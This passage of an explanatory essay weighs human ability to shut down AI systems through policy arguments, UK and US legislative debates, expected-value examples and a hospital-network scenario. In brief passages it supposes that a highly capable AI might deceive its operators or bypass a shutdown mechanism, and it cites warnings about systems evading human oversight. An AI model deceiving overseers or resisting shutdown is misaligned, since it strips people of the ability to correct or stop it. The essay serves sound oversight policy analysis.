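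People can also measure and limit their dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue to keep people involved in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries that adopt it may lose ground to those that don't. They also warn that relying on the state for protection from AI companies makes people more dependent on the state.

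A useful measure of people's ability to shut down AI would be how long an essential service could run with its AI switched off, and whether that time is getting shorter. But even a right that is hard to use is worth something, just as workers who can barely afford to strike still bargain from a better position than workers who are legally forbidden to.

### Resisting the pressure to restart

Stopping a system also achieves little if people soon turn it back on. Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, uses the term "reactivation resistance" for people's ability to keep a system off when institutions, colleagues and their own habits push them to restart it. Conitzer's proposal for shutdown safety valves assumes that restarting will take deliberate human judgment. Kim is concerned that long use of a system may change the people who judge whether to restart it.

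The evidence for this is still limited. In Kim's survey of 301 US adults, people who used AI more for practical tasks felt closer to it. Kim concludes that the use came first, but a survey taken at a single time can't establish the order. Better evidence comes from a study that followed 234 university students in Singapore and found that habitual use predicted growing attachment. Neither study, as Kim describes them, tested whether attached users find it harder to leave a system off.

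Kim's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Within nine days the company refused a military demand, the president imposed a ban and the military ordered a transition, yet the AI work continued with other providers. The dispute doesn't fit the idea very well, because the ban and the order apparently targeted one supplier, and the military wasn't trying to give up AI. The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 fits better, since some of the users who demanded the model back and got it had grown attached to it.

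Kim also observes that Anthropic's chief executive could refuse the Pentagon partly because he didn't depend on the system for his daily work the way a military analyst might. An organisation could apply this by having someone who doesn't use the system decide whether to restart it. That person would feel less pressure but might know less about whether the fault was fixed, so they would need technical advice from people who do use the system.

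### A crude form of control

Stopping a system ends its useful work along with the harmful, and doesn't tell it what to do instead. This makes shutdown particularly ill suited to a kind of failure that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes, in which a system follows a person's immediate intentions perfectly, such as sending a draft or scheduling a meeting, but fails their wider purposes. For example, an assistant might book every meeting its user asks for until no time remains for the work the meetings are about. The user needs an assistant that can raise the problem and a way to correct the assistant, and an off-switch provides neither.

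A stop is crude, but that also makes it useful, because people can use it without understanding why the system is misbehaving or agreeing on what it should do instead. A parliament that can't agree how AI should allocate hospital beds might still agree that the present system has to stop. Being able to stop a system also strengthens gentler forms of control, since a supplier has more reason to fix a fault if its customer can switch the product off.

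People can combine a switch with these finer controls. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for the authority to understand and guide AI systems as well as to override them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest also changing a system's surroundings. For instance, if self-driving cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give the cars a separate lane so that nobody has to stop them each time a bicycle appears.

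## Should shutdown capability be non-negotiable?

People disagree about what a company or government may accept in return for weakening people's ability to stop an AI system, such as an earlier release or a more capable product. Hardly anyone argues that people should be unable to stop one. "Non-negotiable" suggests that no benefit would justify weakening this ability, but people use it and similar terms for at least three different policies.

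An absolute rule would forbid anyone to run a system they can't stop, whatever its benefits. An entry condition would require anyone putting a system into use to show first that they can stop it, just as regulators must certify an aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. A strong default would require a developer to keep the ability to stop its system unless giving that up would bring a very large benefit.

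The differences matter most when a switch breaks. Suppose inspectors find that the off-switch for a city's water-pumping software hasn't worked since the last update. An absolute rule would require the city to take the software out of service immediately by some other means. An entry condition would help only if it applied again after each update, because the software passed at launch. A strong default would let the city keep pumping during the repair if an interruption would be worse than running without a working switch. None of these policies settles when to use a working switch, so a company can treat its ability to stop a system as non-negotiable and still weigh the consequences each time it considers stopping it.

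The *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls human control non-negotiable, comes closest to an absolute rule, though its signatories endorse only its spirit. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill he was supporting, H.R. 9917, is weaker. It would impose a continuing duty to maintain a working switch, but only on the largest commercial developers, and it would excuse a defective switch if the company repaired it within 30 days.

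British guidance for regulators sounds absolute, calling the ability to intervene in a system "vital", "irrespective of a system's safety and level of autonomy". But the House of Lords Library notes that the UK has no legislation specific to AI, and the principles behind the guidance are non-statutory. Thorstad demands that designers show the danger is worth the safety tax. This fits treating shutdown capability as a default rather than an absolute requirement, although he is discussing the design of agents, not external switches.

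### Why a case-by-case judgement may not be enough

Suppose an AI system brings the public a benefit of 10 units a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that from the second year onwards it does 50 units of harm a year instead. If nobody can stop it, its expected value is 10 for the first year plus 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 450 for the other nine, or 73 in total. If people can stop it as soon as the harm begins, they avoid the 450 and the expected value rises to 95.5. The ability to stop it is therefore worth 22.5, even though there is a 95% chance that nobody will use it. A company that asked only whether the system was worth running would conclude that it was, even without a way to stop it, and might not build one.

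The argument for requiring a shutdown switch is stronger when people can't undo the loss. If they could, the company might simply add a switch after the first bad year, but by then the system may have copied itself onto other people's machines, or the staff who used to do its work may have left. A government can repeal an unnecessary requirement after wasting some money, but it may not get a second chance to impose a necessary one. The switch is useful only if there is some warning, because stopping the system after the entire loss has happened saves nothing.

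People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is can still agree to require a shutdown switch. If the switch costs 3 units to build and maintain, it is worth the cost once the chance of harm exceeds about 0.7%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% can both support it.

On its own, this ordinary comparison of harms and benefits supports only a strong default. The case for a stricter rule depends on who would make the comparison, and under what pressure. Suppose companies request 100 exemptions from a shutdown requirement, and five deserve one because a switch would do more harm than good. Each deserved exemption gains 10 and each undeserved one loses 5. A regulator who refuses all of them forgoes a gain of 50. A regulator who grants the five, but also a tenth of the other 95, gains 50 and loses 47.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If lobbying or a launch date raises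 the error rate to a fifth, the exemptions do a net harm of 45.

Refusing every request is therefore better than using discretion unless the regulator rejects about nine in ten bad requests. A company judging its own requests is unlikely to reject that many. A promise that a company can revise is also closer to a default than it appears. Anthropic's commitment to pause training looked firm until the company withdrew it in February 2026.

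A rule without exemptions also protects the companies that comply with it. In the two-firm model, a firm has reason to keep its off-switch only if its rival must keep one too. Once one firm gets an exemption, the other has good reason to ask for one too.

Some supporters of H.R. 9917 think a shutdown switch would also benefit developers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, in the announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible, since a bank has good reason to reject an agent it can't stop. If customers reward working switches, developers will build them without a law, but a law would still help because buyers can't easily tell whether a switch works. An outside inspection would let an honest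 developer prove that its switch does.

A reliable shutdown switch doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of accidents. Suppose a switch prevents 80% of accidents wherever people use AI agents, and people then feel safe enough to use agents in six times as many places. Accidents would rise by a fifth. The extra use may well be worth it, but the switch would have made AI more useful without making the public safer.

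### Britain's refusal

A government can want the power to shut down AI systems and still doubt that it should act alone. In 2026, members of both houses of the British parliament tried to add a last-resort power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring more sectors under existing security regulations, according to Westminster Brief's record of a Lords debate. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of a Labour MP's proposal, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar measures in the Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

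Andy Burnham's government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, Press Association).

That is true of models running in other countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, sympathised with the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. According to Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, he thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of the companies that provide the models and infrastructure. The headline of Hale (2026) is blunter: *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*.

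Sobel's amendment, though, was meant only to stop machines in data centres that British law covers. A minister could use such a power against a rogue agent in a data centre outside London, even though copies in Virginia would keep running. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. The objection is therefore a poor reason to go without a British switch for incidents in Britain, even though the switch can't be relied on against a system that has spread worldwide.

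The government gave another reason in December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and that passing one could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In a January debate, Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, had acknowledged a similar fear that technologists and technology "will simply go elsewhere" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)).

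British users lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else, and *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) asked whether the country was ready to be cut off from the latest technology. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hadn't offered the UK's AI Security Institute access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says the institute's early access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspect, of the US government. Without access to a model, the institute will find it harder to advise anyone on when to stop it.

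How much access to AI products Britain would lose under a shutdown law depends on what the law requires. A company that has a working switch loses little by demonstrating it, and would probably worry more about a minister having the power to turn its product off. A law could therefore start by requiring the demonstration. A developer might still decide that the British market is too small to justify another inspection, and the government can't rule that out in advance.

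The same bill may still give ministers a different kind of off-switch. Government amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order certain providers of essential services to disable or stop using another company's products. The minister would have to believe that using the product could threaten national security and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be foreign and provide the service from abroad. The power isn't specific to AI. A minister could presumably use it to make an electricity company disconnect from an AI model in California, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

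Such an order is useful only if the electricity company can manage without the model. ITPro reports the criticism that the kill-switch proposals solve half the problem unless British firms also rely less on foreign technology, and that criticism applies here too.

### Abuse, false assurance and cost

A government that can order a product disconnected can also use that power to punish the company that makes it. Under the British government's amendments, a minister could cite national security to withhold the reasons for an order, skip the consultation or forbid the recipient to reveal that the order exists. Secrecy may be necessary when publicity would alert an attacker, but it would also make misuse hard to detect. The June order against Anthropic also came in a private letter.

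Outsiders could attack a switch too. Some models in ShutdownMod stopped in response to most forged requests, and Nvidia objects to off-switches in chips because hackers might take control of the switches. Signed orders, several keyholders, automatic expiry and court review would reduce these dangers. These safeguards don't fully answer the objection about governments, because an official with proper authority and a plausible reason can follow every procedure and still have a bad motive.

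A shutdown switch can also make a developer careless about alignment, the work of trying to give a model goals that people would endorse. Suppose that work leaves a 2% chance that the model becomes dangerous. The developer installs a switch it believes is 95% reliable and puts less effort into alignment, so the chance rises to 4%. It now expects a 0.2% chance of a dangerous model that it can't stop. If the switch actually works only half the time, that chance is 2%, the same as before the developer installed it.

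Frequent, realistic tests would reveal most of that gap. Some of the work on shutdown also helps alignment research, since a monitor that alerts staff when a model should be stopped gives researchers examples of what went wrong in training. But money, staff and chips are limited. The extra computing power that OpenAI now uses for monitoring, for example, isn't available for alignment research. A rule that covered only off-switches might therefore shift effort towards whatever the inspectors check.

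Everyday failures justify the cheaper measures, even for people who consider a catastrophe very unlikely. A shop, for example, needs to be able to stop an agent that is issuing mistaken refunds. Those people have a much stronger case against paying for off-switches in every advanced chip or the monitoring of home computers, which make sense only if the danger is fairly large. One could reasonably insist that every operator be able to revoke its agents' keys and end their programs, while requiring supporters of a global mechanism to show that it is worth the money and the intrusion.

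### An AI system in a hospital network

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that stopping a system can kill people who depend on it. On 3 June 2024, criminals encrypted the files of Synnovis, which processes blood tests for the National Health Service. The attack delayed 11,000 appointments and halted blood transfusions, according to a speech in the House of Commons recorded by Westminster Brief. Suddenly shutting down an AI system that did similar work might affect patients in much the same way.

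Suppose a network of 12 hospitals uses one AI system to assign beds, order blood and drugs, direct ambulances and warn nurses about patients who are getting worse. After an update, monitoring shows signs that the system is sending some ambulances to hospitals that can't treat the patients. If the fault is real, leaving the system on for another day will lead to ten deaths. Switching everything off for the day will lead to six if staff have never practised working without it.

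The network should stop the system if ten times the chance that the fault is real is greater than the number of deaths that stopping would cause. The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes with preparation, and it assumes that each kind of stop ends the fault completely.

| What the network can do | Lives lost by stopping for a day | Chance of a real fault needed to justify stopping |
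|---|---|---|
| Switch everything off, with no fallback | 6 | More than 60% |
| Switch everything off, with practised fallback procedures | 1 | More than 10% |
| Suspend only the ambulance function, with dispatchers ready to take over | 0.2 | More than 2% |

The best-prepared network can stop on a suspicion, while an unprepared one has to be fairly sure that something is wrong before it acts, and patients may die while it investigates. But a narrow stop may miss part of the problem. If the faulty data also affected bed assignments, so that suspending the ambulance function saved only five of the ten lives, the threshold for stopping would rise to 4% and staff would have to look for the rest of the fault.

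The network can start more gently by making the system advisory, so that it recommends a hospital and a dispatcher decides. If that isn't enough, staff can suspend the ambulance function, then restore the version from before the update, and finally disconnect everything. They should be able to skip steps, because there is no time to try each one when an agent is tampering with drug orders.

The fallback procedures are mostly routine. Every ward prints a list of its patients and their medicines each hour. Blood orders revert to last week's quantities until someone changes them. Hospitals take turns working a shift without the system, which costs less than a drill across the whole network and shows managers how long they could cope without it. The network also has to keep enough trained dispatchers and nurses to run these procedures, so it can't save as much on wages as it may have hoped. But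 it would need many of the same preparations for a power failure, a ransomware attack or a supplier's bankruptcy, so only part of the cost comes from keeping the ability to stop the AI.

Sharing authority can protect the hospitals against a false order, but it slows shutdown somewhat. Suppose the medical director, the head of computing and an official at the health regulator can each order a full shutdown, and an attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving or coercing any one of them. If one person's order is enough and the three chances are independent, the attacker succeeds about 14% of the time. If two have to agree, that falls to 0.7%. But if each of them answers the phone 90% of the time, requiring two also lowers the chance of reaching enough people to order a genuine shutdown, from 99.9% to 97.2%. A sensible arrangement would let a single dispatcher suspend the ambulance function, where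 a mistake does little harm, and require two people for a full shutdown.

A shutdown by the model's developer is harder to plan for. The developer might have to stop the model everywhere because of an attack unrelated to the hospitals. Exempting them would protect patients, but it would also leave copies of a dangerous model running where people are most reluctant to turn it off. The hospitals could instead keep an older version on separate machines with no internet connection. H.R. 9917 would have the Department of Homeland Security consider this kind of backup. If the older version had the same fault, the backup wouldn't work and the hospitals would have to return to printed lists.

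In this example, an entry condition works better than an absolute rule. The network shouldn't give the system a job until it has shown that people, or a simpler machine, can take the job back, and it should show this again after every major update. Once patients depend on the system, ordering its removal as soon as a switch fails a test could lead to six deaths. The network should instead limit the system to giving advice while engineers repair the switch. The simpler machine matters for services such as a power grid, where people can't react quickly enough to replace a controller that makes adjustments every second.

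### Altman and Brockman's proposal

This kind of preparation assumes that the system won't outwit its operators. A system far more capable than they are might deceive them or bypass the shutdown mechanism, so limiting capability could help keep an off-switch usable.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it at the cost of human control over the future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They think every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

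That statement is worded as an absolute rule, but the two principles that accompany it are more flexible. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes both. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This condition must be met before each threshold is crossed, and it applies to capabilities rather than products.

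Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct fragments. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity doesn't measure whether anyone could stop the model. Altman and Brockman also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what an operator with an off-switch needs to know.

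The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh if someone independent decides when to raise a limit, but about right if the developers decide for themselves.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", and would require something like a global surveillance regime, which still might not work. A company can consistently accept this and still refuse to build something that it can't prevent others from building. But a shared limit would have to restrain the others too, so it would need at least some of that surveillance.

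Altman and Brockman also say competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. They want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Hours earlier, Dario Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced two measures at Anthropic. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These are small steps compared with a limit on superintelligence, but Anthropic can take them without waiting for its rivals, and an outside evaluator could check the dates.

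### Disagreements that remain

People's estimates of the danger differ too much for them to agree on how much to spend. Dacombe reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10%. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Lord Fairfax opened the January debate in the Lords with a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Thorstad, by contrast, thinks the arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown depend on assumptions that nobody has justified.

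If Hubinger is right, a system of chip licences and inspections looks well worth the money, even if it is expensive. If the chance is one in a million, the system is probably a waste of money, although ordinary off-switches would still be worthwhile. Tests on current models can narrow this disagreement only a little, because much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

It is also unclear whether rivals would accept a common rule. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, according to Constantin. An agreement on off-switches should be easier to reach than one on the pace of development, because a country that is ahead could keep its lead. Inspectors could also watch a company shut down a model they know about, though finding a secret copy would be much harder. Reynolds's point that no country could pass an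 AI law by itself is a reason to negotiate with other governments, but no country will go first if each treats it as a reason to wait.

Even people who agree on the danger and on a common rule may disagree about who should control shutdown. Altman said earlier in 2026 that concentrating data and computing power in a few companies or governments would heighten the risks, and that "democratization of AI is the only fair and safe path forward" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*). Critics doubt that his company, OpenAI, can be neutral. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reports, but pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly policies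 and has Brockman as one of its main donors.

Someone who trusts neither companies nor governments might want both to have a switch, with a court limiting how long a government order lasts. This guards against a company that refuses to shut its system down and, to some extent, against an official who orders shutdowns too readily. It doesn't help when the company and the government both want a dangerous system to stay on, as they might if the government were one of the company's largest customers. To cover that case, an independent body would need access to the evidence and the legal power to demand a shutdown.
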